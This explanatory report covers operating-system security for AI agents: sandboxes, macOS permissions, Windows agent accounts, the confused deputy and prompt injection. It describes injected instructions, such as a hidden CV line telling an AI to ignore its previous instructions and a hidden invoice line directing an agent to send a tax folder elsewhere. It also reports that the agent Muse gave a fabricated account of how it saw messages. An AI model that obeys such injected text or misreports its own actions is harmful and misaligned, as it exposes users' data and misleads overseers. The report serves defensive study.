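# Operating-system security for AI agents and on-device AI models

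## What does an operating system protect, and why do AI agents and local models strain it?

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and shares it among programs. Windows, macOS, iOS, Android and Linux all decide which program may read a file, switch on the camera, reach the network or control another app. Engineers settled most of the rules for those decisions before AI agents existed. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening files, running code or operating apps. Agents strain the rules because nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do. AI models that run on a person's phone or laptop also strain the rules, because they need a lot of memory and processing power and the company that made the model may want to keep it secret from the device's owner.

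### The kernel and its checks

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. The processor enforces that control by running the kernel in a privileged mode (ring 0, on many chips) and ordinary programs in an unprivileged mode. A running program is a process, and each process has its own memory, which other processes cannot normally read.

To read a file from disk, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel in a fixed format. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) give the example of Unix-like systems, where almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one call named "read". That makes the call a good place for a security check. Security researchers call the mechanism that performs this check a reference monitor. They expect that no program can bypass it or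 tamper with it, and that an expert can verify that it works.

The kernel mostly checks identity. Each process carries the identity of the user account that started it, and each file has an owner and a record of who may read, change or run it. When a process tries to use a file, the kernel compares the two and allows or refuses access. A permission is a rule of this kind that lets a named program use a named resource. A sandbox is an enforced limit on what a program can read, change or contact, even where the user's account would allow more.

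### Why phones isolate apps and desktops mostly do not

User accounts date from the era of time-sharing, when many people worked on one machine and needed protection from each other. They do that well, but they do very little to protect people from their own programs. A word processor, a game and a script from a web forum all run under the same account, so each can open any file the user can open just by naming it. The power a program has simply because it runs under a user's account, without asking for each use, is called ambient authority.

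On a traditional desktop, once a user starts a ransomware program, it can encrypt their documents and demand money for the key without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or breaking any of the system's rules. It runs under the user's account, which has the right to rewrite those files. In *The Android Platform Security Model*, Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) use this example to explain why Android, Google's phone system, departs from the desktop design. They make the same point about malware that copies browser login tokens or the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

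Android runs on the Linux kernel and uses Linux user accounts to separate apps. As the Android Open Source Project explains in *Application Sandbox*, every app gets its own user ID and its own process. The same protections that kept one person from opening another's files therefore keep a game from opening a banking app's files. Google has since added other layers, including a filter on the system calls an app may make and, for newer apps, a separate set of mandatory rules for each one.

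Apple's phones use a similar approach. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes a sandbox around every third-party app. Each app has its own home directory and can reach other information only through services that the system provides. Access to sensitive features also depends on entitlements, which are capabilities that the platform owner grants to an app through its code signature. The signature prevents anyone from quietly adding an entitlement later. Apple enforces access rules for calendars, contacts, photos, the camera and the microphone on both its phones and its computers.

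The principle behind this, as Mayrhofer and colleagues state it, is that Android does not treat apps as "fully authorized agents for user actions". They were writing about ordinary apps, but the phrase describes fairly well what people now want an AI agent to be. The phone model, which is much the safer of the two, therefore also hinders agents more. To move a photo from one app to another on Android, the user has to pick the receiving app, the sending app has to offer the photo, and the receiving app has to accept it. The system then hands over only that photo. An agent that works across six apps has to repeat this process each time it moves something between them.

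Macs sandbox only some apps. Apple requires the sandbox for anything in the Mac App Store, according to Apple's *App Sandbox*, but developers who distribute their apps elsewhere can leave it out. The sandbox is optional there because many apps could not do their jobs inside one, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026), an explainer for Mac users. An image editor, for example, needs access to the pictures folder and perhaps the camera. Each exemption requires another entitlement, and some apps have so many that the sandbox may no longer prevent much. Even without a sandbox, an app cannot list the contents of certain protected folders until macOS's privacy controls authorise it.

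Agents tend to run without a sandbox. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists things a sandboxed Mac app may not do, including using accessibility interfaces in assistive apps, sending commands to arbitrary other apps, and closing other apps. An agent that operates a Mac for someone needs some of those powers, so it usually has to run unsandboxed. Windows and Linux also offer sandboxes, but an ordinary program that a user downloads and runs on either system typically gets all of the account's permissions.

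### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard remedy for excess authority is the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task needs. This limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks. The principle is hard to apply, and a story from the 1970s shows one reason why.

*The Confused Deputy*, by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes an incident at his employer, Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a system directory. Staff gave it permission to write files in that directory so that it could save statistics about its own use. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the request, found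 that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler's code was correct when it was written, and the operating system applied its rule as designed. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that access. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. Under that scheme, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which the customer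 did not have.

Least privilege on its own would not have saved Tymshare. The compiler did need to write in that directory.

### What changes when a model picks the actions

Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent is usually built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text but cannot read or change files by itself. A surrounding program, the runtime, gives the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as one that reads files and one that sends email. The model writes a tool call, and the runtime executes it and appends the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to write the next call. The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit.

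The developer of an ordinary app writes code for a fixed set of tasks and chooses permissions to suit, and an analyst with the code can check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), however, observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the user's request may be the only intention behind an agent's action, with none from a developer. They add that there is no fixed program to analyse, because the agent in effect writes many small programs as it goes.

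Their worked example uses GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track problems with it. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be allowed to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but not to touch anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. These permissions are easy to list once the user has made the request, but nobody could have listed them when the user installed the agent. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change again. Clearing the agent's accumulated text first would be secure, but the agent would lose whatever it had gathered. Keeping the text means working out new permissions while it still contains words from strangers.

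*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for a new operating-system design, describes the problem as a mismatch between the task a user authorises and the resources the system grants. A user may ask only for a summary of a project's experimental results, but the process that does the work often receives broad permission to read files, as well as the ability to use the network and start other programs.

Web browsers already run unreviewed code from strangers, and Christodorescu and colleagues treat them as the nearest precedent for agents. But a browser loads most scripts from an explicit address, so it has a record of where each one came from, and it confines them with fixed rules. The origin of an agent's instructions is hard to establish, and training a model to rank some instructions above others helps only some of the time. Software that does unplanned things is therefore not new, but agents lack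 a dependable record of whose wishes a given action serves, which is Hardy's problem with many more than two masters.

### Prompt injection

Attackers exploit that gap through prompt injection. They place text in material an agent reads, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores job applications. A candidate can manipulate the system without having access to it, by hiding a line in a CV that tells it to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

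In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned colleagues against equating prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model doesn't separate them. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection in the way that good practice can eliminate SQL injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which means designers must find other ways to limit the damage it can do.

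Banning all outside instructions would not work either because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents need to act on text they find while working. A tool's manual, for example, should change an agent's behaviour. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. An attack differs in who wrote the text and how far it moves the agent from its task, and a kernel cannot determine either from a system call.

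*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) both argue that designers should treat the model as a kernel treats any process, as a component that might do anything, and enforce limits from outside it. These limits hold whether a bad action results from an attacker, an ordinary error or a flaw in the model's training. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that enforcement cannot show that the policy matched what the user meant.

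Most current agents fall short of this. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, searched agent software for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks. They found true equivalents for 11 and none for 65, and most of the missing ones were protections. They say this is because the makers of agents treated the model as cooperative, whereas operating-system designers assumed that a running program may be hostile. The title is a metaphor that slightly overstates an agent's access, since an agent under an ordinary account does not gain the kernel's control of the hardware. By default it does gain the user's full authority, which on a personal computer covers nearly everything the user would mind losing.

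### The invoice example

Suppose a user asks an agent to total a folder of invoices and email the result. One of the invoices came from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to send the user's tax folder to a stranger's address.

The user never asked for that and would refuse if asked. The danger is that the model mistakes the hidden line for part of its task. Whether the tax folder then leaves the machine depends on the defences around the agent, which vary considerably in what they can catch.

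### Models on the user's own device

The agent's model may run on a company's servers or on the user's own phone or computer. The second arrangement is called on-device inference, where "inference" means running a trained model. The model can then work without a connection and without sending private material to a model provider. On-device inference does not prevent prompt injection. A local model can misread the poisoned invoice just as a remote one can, and the email tool still connects to the internet.

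A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. They come as a file, which is often very large. For example, eight billion weights at half a byte each take up about four gigabytes. Anyone with the file, suitable software and enough memory can run the model.

Three kinds of processor can do a model's arithmetic. The CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and ordinary programs. It can also run a model, but often slowly. The GPU, built for graphics, performs the same operation on many numbers at once, which is most of what a model requires. A neural processor, or NPU, has circuits specialised for a model's arithmetic and uses less power, which helps on battery-powered devices. The operating system and its drivers determine which programs can use each processor, and for how long.

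A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory the main operating system cannot read. Phones already use such hardware. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe Android devices that keep cryptographic keys where even the Linux kernel cannot reach them. Keeping a model's weights secret means protecting far more data than a key contains.

An attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, about what software a device or server is running. Before showing an account, a bank's app might use one to check that nobody has altered the phone's system software. A user might want one from a remote server as evidence of how it will handle the data they send.

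Operating systems have traditionally protected a machine's users from one another and from outsiders. Model weights and attestation reverse this arrangement, because a model maker that ships secret weights wants them protected from the machine's owner, and an app that requires attestation checks the owner's device.

### Whose rules

Traditional operating systems mostly based permissions on what the user had allowed. On Android, according to Mayrhofer and colleagues, an action should go ahead only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all consent. On a work phone, the employer's administrator can become a fourth party. AI adds the model maker, and regulators have also taken an interest.

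Even the invoice task brings these people's interests into conflict. The user wants to get the total easily and wants the tax folder to stay where it is. An employer's administrator may not want any outside model to process company invoices. The developer of the email app may object to other software reading its screen and pressing its buttons. The model maker wants people to use the model but doesn't want competitors to copy its weights. The platform owner, a company such as Apple, Google or Microsoft, controls the operating system and its rules for apps, and may well offer its own assistant.

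Mayrhofer and colleagues, who work at Google, acknowledge that if the platform is regarded as a single entity, it is both a party to the agreement and its enforcer, with too much power over everyone else. They prefer to regard it as many components that restrain each other, so that the part that plays a video, for instance, cannot open files the user has not shared. This is good protection against a faulty or compromised component, but it does not restrain the company behind the platform, which can set the policy for all the components at once. A regulator can restrain the company, and the European Union issued a decision on Android in July 2026.

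## How do permissions decide what an agent may read and control?

On a Mac, an agent that runs outside the sandbox starts with the user's ambient authority, but macOS withholds some of it. An app needs the user's specific consent to read data such as messages, mail and photos, or to use powers such as recording the screen and controlling other apps. Apple calls this system Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). People argued publicly about it in autumn 2026 because agents had begun asking for its two broadest permissions and users were granting them.

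### How a Mac checks a request

Suppose an agent uses an ordinary system call to open the file where Apple's Messages app stores its conversations. The kernel's older rules would allow this, since the user owns the file and started the agent. But Apple protects the file's location, so macOS holds the call while a background program, tccd, looks for a decision on whether to allow access.

The first step is to identify the app making the request. Malware could copy an app's name, so tccd relies on the code signature, which ties the app to its developer and which an impostor can't match. An update from the same developer passes this check and keeps the app's permissions. When one program starts another, macOS may hold the first one responsible for both. For example, if someone starts a coding agent by typing a command in Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, macOS will usually attribute the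 agent's requests to Terminal. If Terminal has permission to read everything, the agent and anything else the person runs there can read everything too.

Next, tccd checks a database in which each entry records an app, a kind of access and a decision. Each user has one of these databases, and a machine-wide database holds the broadest permissions. System Integrity Protection, which stops even an administrator's programs from altering core parts of macOS, protects the machine-wide database, so an app can't simply add its own entry there.

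If the database has a matching entry, macOS follows it without asking the user. If not, the result depends on the permission. For access to the microphone or the Documents folder, macOS shows a prompt and saves the answer. For the broadest permissions, the user has to turn the app on in System Settings, and the call fails until they do.

A saved decision lasts until someone changes it, and it covers an app's access to a kind of data, whatever the purpose. When an agent looks for an old message, tccd receives the same request from the app for the file whether the user asked for the search or a hidden line in an invoice prompted it.

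TCC also doesn't always work correctly. Mac developer Tsai (2026) reports in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that customers regularly write in about problems with it. For example, a user adds an app to a permission list, but the app doesn't appear there. An undocumented Terminal command sometimes fixes this. When it doesn't, the customer may have to turn off System Integrity Protection or even reinstall macOS.

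### Full Disk Access and accessibility

Full Disk Access removes TCC's protection from nearly all the user's stored data at once. Apple created it for programs such as backup tools, which need to read protected data such as mail. iPhones and iPads, which sandbox every third-party app, have no equivalent.

The accessibility permission lets an app read what is in another app's window and press its buttons. Apple built it for screen readers, voice control and other assistive technology, which do these things for people who can't. An agent that works by screen automation needs the same access. During testing of macOS 27, Apple renamed the setting "Device Control and Data Access", which describes it much more clearly. According to Hackett's (2026) *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, Apple warns beside the setting in version 27.2 that an app with this access can send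 email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any app on the Mac.

An agent can do more with both Full Disk Access and accessibility permission than with either alone. Full Disk Access would let it search ten years of messages but not press "send". Accessibility permission would let it press "send", but to search the messages it would have to scroll through them on screen.

OpenAI's Messages plugin for the ChatGPT Mac app, released in August 2026, searches old texts, summarises group chats, drafts replies and sends them. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports that users must approve Full Disk Access, Accessibility and AppleScript, which lets one app send commands to another. OpenAI told Sataua that it had built the plugin from these existing macOS features and that Apple had not made a new interface for it. To let ChatGPT read data from Messages,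 users therefore had to approve Full Disk Access, which covers nearly every app's data.

OpenAI says the plugin runs on the Mac by default, builds no index of the user's messages, and reads them only when a request calls for it. macOS enforces none of these limits on how ChatGPT uses its access. The permission would also allow ChatGPT to index the messages or read them when no request calls for it.

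TCC can request consent only from the Mac's owner, so the people at the other end of the conversations have no say. The security specialist Paul Walsh told Sataua that the plugin can work like spyware for people who rely on private messaging, because their correspondents can install it without telling them. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thought "spyware" slightly too strong, because the feature is off by default, but agreed that it adds significant risk. Neither suggested that anyone had broken the end-to-end encryption, which protects messages in transit. After a message arrives, any program with permission can read it.

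### Did Muse read a columnist's messages?

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, accused Meta's agent Muse of reading private messages on his Mac. Muse does jobs such as cancelling unused subscriptions and negotiating prices. According to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026), Aten said he had not turned on Full Disk Access. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that Muse can read Messages only if the user enables both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector in Muse.

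The developer Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tried to reproduce what Aten had described. Reece's Mac app, like Muse, runs without a sandbox, so Reece added test code to it that tried to open the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt. Reece then tried to have the app control Terminal and read the file through Terminal's Full Disk Access. macOS displayed a prompt for permission to control Terminal, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed.

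These tests make Meta's account more likely. They show that an unsandboxed app can't read the messages by default, and that one obvious way around the block is visible to the user. But they don't reveal how Aten's Mac was set up that day. Aten might have granted the permission earlier and forgotten, or TCC might have malfunctioned, as it does for some of Tsai's customers.

Muse's first explanation was that it had seen the messages in Aten's notifications. Reece concludes that this was fabricated, and it made the dispute harder to settle. A language model's description of its own actions is generated text and may have little to do with what the program did. The consent database would not have settled the dispute either, because it stores an app's permissions but no history of what the app has read.

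### The flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app

On 2 October, *WIRED* published details of a security flaw that Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation had discovered in the ChatGPT app for Mac. An attacker could use it only if malware was already running on the Mac. The Taiwanese news report *Apple 擬收緊 Mac 讀檔權限，ChatGPT 已修補漏洞凸顯 AI 代理風險* (林, 2026) summarises how it worked. Parts of the app checked where their instructions came from, and they trusted a particular script interpreter, a program that runs whatever script it receives. Malware could pass its own script to the interpreter, and the app would then carry out the instructions because they appeared to come from a trusted source.

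Malware could use this route to read the user's ChatGPT history and get into their browser sessions, according to *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* (Loupia, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on 25 September, a week before the details came out.

This was a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described at Tymshare, and it didn't depend on the model misreading anything. TCC restricts ordinary malware on a Mac as it does any other program, but malware that can give orders to an app with broad permissions needs no permissions of its own. Every broad permission a user gives an agent therefore makes a bug in that agent's app more useful to an attacker.

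### What Apple changed

Apple responded on the day *WIRED*'s report appeared, though its notice named neither company. Apple said that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could put users at risk, exposing their files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. It expected the danger to grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. Apple said that in future users would be able to grant such access only "with very explicit user action".

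The details appeared on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Apple could still change them before the public release.

The largest change to Full Disk Access is that users can now grant only part of the access an app requests. When an app requests full access, the default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user selects. Users can still grant full access, but doing so takes longer. According to Tsai, the user clicks "Bypass System Protections", then a red "OK" button for each type of data the app could reach, then "Turn On Full Disk Access", and finally enters a password and confirms again. A red stop sign then appears beside the app's name in one of the settings lists.

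Apple also divided "Device Control and Data Access" in two. One half, called Accessibility again, is for assistive technology. The other, "System & App Protection Override", is for programs that automate other apps, which will presumably include most agents. Here too, users can grant part of a request, for example by letting an agent control Mail but not Messages. They can also make an app ask every time. *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) quotes a warning from Apple's support document that an app given the full bypass can see every window, including those in the background, and record every keystroke.

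macOS shows an indicator in the menu bar while one app controls another through the new override. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that early testers complained they couldn't dismiss it. One tester wanted to hide it for window managers, small utilities that rearrange windows all day. Viticci mentions a Terminal command that apparently turns the indicator off.

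Makers of backup software and assistive technology can apply to Apple for an entitlement that gives their new users the simpler process from before 27.3. For now, apps Apple already knows about can keep the old process without the entitlement. Existing permissions also carry over, so anyone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in August will not have to grant it again in 27.3.

These changes would have reduced the harm from the ChatGPT flaw but not prevented it, because malware that takes over an app with access to two folders can reach only those two folders. They would have helped less with the Muse dispute, because a stop sign makes it easier to see whether an app has access but doesn't show what the app has read.

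In the invoice example, the user could now let the agent read the invoice folder and control Mail, and deny it everything else. This protects the tax folder only if it is inside a protected folder that the user hasn't granted. If the invoices and tax records are both in Documents, granting access to Documents lets the agent read both. A folder the user created elsewhere in the home directory may have no TCC protection, since macOS has traditionally guarded specific locations, such as Documents, Downloads and the mail store, and relied on the older rules for the rest.

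### Do users gain control?

Tsai's main complaint about the new process is that an app can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has granted. The developer has to write instructions telling the user to open System Settings, find the right folders and click through the confirmations. Apple tells users to contact the developer if they don't know which folders to choose.

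Being unable to ask for access during a task is an especially serious weakness for agents, because their needs change with each request. The user has to guess in advance what an agent will need, such as the invoices folder, and granting everything is the easiest way to avoid leaving something out.

Tsai would also like a read-only option. An agent that totals invoices doesn't need to change them, and with read-only access a mistake or an attack couldn't damage the originals. The agent could still leak them. To prevent leaks, Tsai uses a separate tool to block most apps from the network, and so worries less about apps reading files than about apps changing them.

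Apple has also made granting Full Disk Access take more steps. Since 2019, macOS had usually added an app to the Full Disk Access list automatically when the app tried to open a protected folder, and the user only had to turn on a switch. In the beta, the user has to click a plus button and find the app on the disk, and can no longer drag its icon into the list. Kevin Grant, quoted by Tsai, doubts that developers will test their apps with every combination of folders a user might allow, or that users will understand the combinations they have chosen.

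Others were relieved. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, had worried that the company would tighten its rules too far, but found that the changes "give users *more*, not less, control over their Macs". Viticci had feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access, and suggests that the new choices may help other companies' agents. Someone who doesn't trust Meta or OpenAI with a whole Mac might still trust them with one folder, if the companies make their apps work that way.

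Viticci also has some sympathy for the view that the warnings are convenient for Apple. Users see a row of red buttons when they choose a competitor's agent. Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access to their data, but users don't go through the same screens to grant it, and it doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. There may be good security reasons to treat a built-in component differently. Apple also decides which developers get the entitlement that spares their users the warnings.

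I don't expect the two sides to disagree on the technical question for long, because most of what Tsai asks for would fit within Apple's design. If apps could name the folders they need, users could judge a specific request.

### Consent to six folders on Windows

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which an agent runs under its own account. That account doesn't inherit the user's ambient authority, so Windows has to grant the agent access to the user's files, whereas macOS has to restrict access the agent already has.

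Windows can give an agent access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first version, an agent could access all six as soon as someone turned the feature on. In preview builds that Microsoft described in December 2025, Windows asks the user when an agent requests access. The user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent.

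Windows keeps separate settings for each agent, but a single choice covers all six folders, so a user who wants an agent to sort photos must also give it access to Documents. The macOS beta divides folder access more finely. Windows also grants reading and writing together, so it has the same gap that Tsai found in macOS. Whatever the setting, an agent can reach folders that are open to every signed-in user, such as public ones.

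Microsoft's own principles for the feature say that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Choosing "Allow always" for six folders meets none of these criteria. Microsoft calls the feature experimental and has promised finer controls before general release.

The consent requirement applies only to agents that use this arrangement. A developer can ship an agent as an ordinary Windows program, which needs no consent to open the same folders.

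### What an employer can decide for its staff

On work computers, the company may be the one who should decide on permissions, rather than the person clicking "Allow". Companies can use device management software to send each computer a profile of settings. For years, such a profile could grant a Mac app the accessibility permission without prompting the user. Makers of security tools relied on this, since a tool that watches for intruders isn't much use if employees can deny it permission.

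macOS 27.0 removes a profile's ability to grant accessibility permission, according to documentation quoted by an Apple engineer in the developer forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*. Apple's deployment guide says a single prompt replaces it, showing the names of the organisation and the app and the organisation's reason for asking. The prompt can cover accessibility, the camera, the microphone, location and several other permissions together. An employee who selects "Allow" accepts the organisation's settings all at once, while one who selects "Not Now" gets the usual separate prompts later.

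Developers of workplace monitoring and security software objected in another thread, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. Some of their programs run in the background with no window, so there is no natural moment to show a prompt. Their tests on the fifth beta of macOS 27 also gave conflicting results. One team found that the Mac accepted the old profile but ignored the accessibility part, so an administrator's records would show a permission the app didn't have. Another team found that the profile worked on a freshly erased Mac, but the user could now turn the permission off, and turning it back on didn't restore it. Apple's engineer said that the company was still fixing bugs, but that it intended to let users refuse: "We really want the user to be in control here." According to a later post, the profile worked and users could turn the permission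 off and on again normally.

The first team found, however, that the old profile still granted Full Disk Access centrally. So on the betas they tested, an employer could let an agent read everything on an employee's Mac without asking the employee, but the employee could stop the agent from pressing buttons.

That distinction seems odd, at least for agents, because reading exposes an employee's private messages and those of the people they write to. Apple probably chose it to avoid breaking backup and security software, which needs to read everything to work.

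On Windows, only an administrator can turn on the experimental agent features, and doing so turns them on for every user of the machine. Each agent then has its own setting for access to the six folders. Leaving the features off doesn't stop anyone from running an agent as an ordinary program.

### How well do people answer?

All these designs rely on someone reading a prompt and making a sensible decision. The classic evidence on how often this happens comes from *Android Permissions* (2012), in which Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues surveyed 308 Android phone users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. Only 17% of people in each group paid attention to the list, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

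Those people had already decided to install the app when the list appeared, which is a bad time to ask. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar, Hosseini and colleagues gave 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used a protected resource, and later asked them about some of those occasions. At least 80% of the participants would have liked to block one or more of them, and overall they wanted to block over a third, even though the apps had general permission in every case.

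Some warnings do work, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's warnings about problems with a site's encryption, but 70% of Chrome's. The browsers worded and presented their warnings differently, which suggests that design can matter a lot, although their users and the sites those users visited also differed.

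This gives Apple's red buttons some chance of working, but people can often respond to a browser warning by going to a different site. Someone who has installed an agent to search their messages must grant access or give up the feature, and has probably just read the developer's instructions on which buttons to press. Viticci's prediction that experienced users will "happily click through" the new screens is one writer's guess, but it fits these circumstances.

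More recent figures come from coding agents, many of which ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these prompts. This high rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because careful users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. To measure attention, a researcher would need to know how often people approve harmful requests.

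Another Anthropic measurement, from a 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, is more informative about fatigue. New users let the agent act without asking in about a fifth of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over two-fifths. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching and stepping in instead, which may be reasonable for code that they can check and undo but works less well for a message that has already been sent.

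Users can give OpenAI's Messages plugin standing approval to send texts. OpenAI advises against this because it removes the user's last chance to check a message before it goes out, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT отримав доступ до приватних чатів на Mac* (2026).

A user who grants an agent indefinite permission decides once, when they know least about what the agent will do with it. If the agent asks every time, the user can decide with the facts available, but repeated requests tire people. A user who had approved separate requests to read thirty-nine invoices could easily miss that the fortieth request was for a tax return.

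A permission tied to a task could avoid both problems. For example, the user would approve one request to read the invoices folder and send one email to a named address, and the permission would expire when the job was done. Christodorescu and colleagues wanted this kind of permission for their GitLab example. The macOS beta and the Windows preview don't offer it because they attach permissions to an app or an agent and keep no record of the task.

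Part of this idea is old. When a Mac user picks a file in the standard "Open" window, macOS gives the app access to that file without a further prompt, because picking it already shows what the user wants. An agent could ask its user to pick the invoices folder in the same way. This is harder when the agent discovers what it needs only as it works. Something has to translate "sort out my expenses" into a list of folders and recipients, and if the model does this after reading the invoices, the line the attacker hid in them can influence the list. The user would then see a short, specific and plausible request that included the tax folder.

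## How is an agent's activity separated from the rest of the machine?

Isolation limits which folders an app can reach at all, while permissions control whether it may read them. Suppose the user in the invoice example runs the agent in an environment that contains the invoices folder and none of their other files. The hidden line can still fool the model, but the agent can't open the tax folder, and this protection doesn't depend on anyone answering a permission prompt correctly. Someone still has to choose in advance what the agent can reach and how strong to make the boundary around it.

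### Five places to run an agent

The table lists five common arrangements, from the lightest isolation to the strongest. The host is the user's computer. The attacker is someone who already controls what the agent runs, perhaps through prompt injection. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor is the software that separates it from the host.

| Where the agent's code runs | What it shares with the host | What an attacker would have to break | Cost |
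|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted process | The kernel and usually the user's desktop | The rules for that process, or the kernel | Starts almost as fast as any program, but some tools fail when they meet a rule |
| A separate account and session | The kernel, installed programs and files open to every account | The separation between accounts, or the kernel | Memory for a second session, and the user has to share folders with it |
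| A container | The kernel | The container's settings, or the kernel | Disk space for a second set of programs |
| A small virtual machine | The processor and memory, through the hypervisor | The hypervisor or one of its simulated devices | About 100 milliseconds and 100 megabytes in one case |
| A separate cloud computer | No hardware, only the files and accounts the user gives it | The cloud provider's defences, or those accounts | A fee, a network connection and copying files back and forth |

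Few performance measurements are available. The figures for the small virtual machine come from Microsoft's documentation, as reported in a set of personal notes, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, and describe Nanvix, one of the systems Microsoft supports. Nanvix starts quickly on Windows because it resumes from a saved snapshot, but on Linux it boots from scratch each time. Microsoft calls a restricted process "fast, lightweight" but gives no figure, so it is hard to say how much speed a developer loses by choosing the virtual machine's stronger boundary.

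### Restricting a process on Linux

Linux has no single sandbox for ordinary programs. Developers build one from separate kernel features, and coding agents mostly use namespaces, seccomp and Landlock.

Programs normally share one file tree, one list of running processes and one network, but the kernel can use namespaces to give a process its own version of each. A sandbox can therefore give an agent a file tree that contains only the system's programs, the project folder and an empty home directory. If the agent tries to open the user's tax folder, it gets the same error as for a file that never existed. A process with a new network namespace starts with no connection to the outside.

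Seccomp limits the system calls a process can make. The sandbox gives the kernel a short filter before starting the agent's command, and the kernel then runs the filter on every call. Neither the command nor any program it starts can remove the filter. But the filter can check only the call's number and its raw arguments. A program passes a file name as a memory address, and the filter can't read the name stored there, so seccomp can block opening all files but not one particular file. Developers mainly use it to block calls that normal tools don't need, such as those for inspecting another program's memory.

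Landlock can restrict access to particular files. A program lists the folders it will need, and from then on the kernel blocks its access to all others. This doesn't require an administrator, so it suits an agent that a developer has installed under an ordinary account. But Landlock's rules can only allow access, so a developer who allows the project folder can't exclude one file inside it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines Landlock with seccomp, according to *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Code uses Bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces.

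### Restricting a process on macOS

The macOS kernel contains a general sandbox that developers call Seatbelt. Apple's App Sandbox uses it for whole apps, but a developer can also apply it to a single command. The agent's runtime writes a profile, a list of rules such as "allow writing in this folder and nowhere else", and starts the command under it. Every program the command starts gets the same rules.

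Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt this way. An agent that isn't sandboxed itself can still confine the commands it runs, and TCC's checks also apply. Apple has for years labelled Seatbelt's command-line tool as deprecated, which means developers shouldn't build on it, but the tool still works. Much of the protection around coding agents on the Mac therefore depends on a tool that Apple has never promised to keep.

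Seatbelt is weakest on network access. According to the notes on MXC, Microsoft's documentation says that Seatbelt can't allow or refuse connections by host name or internet address, and suggests using a proxy.

### Why the connection goes through a proxy

Linux has a similar problem with host names. The kernel identifies a connection's destination by numeric address, and one address may serve thousands of unrelated websites. Enforcing a rule such as "only github.com" therefore requires a component that can identify the host name.

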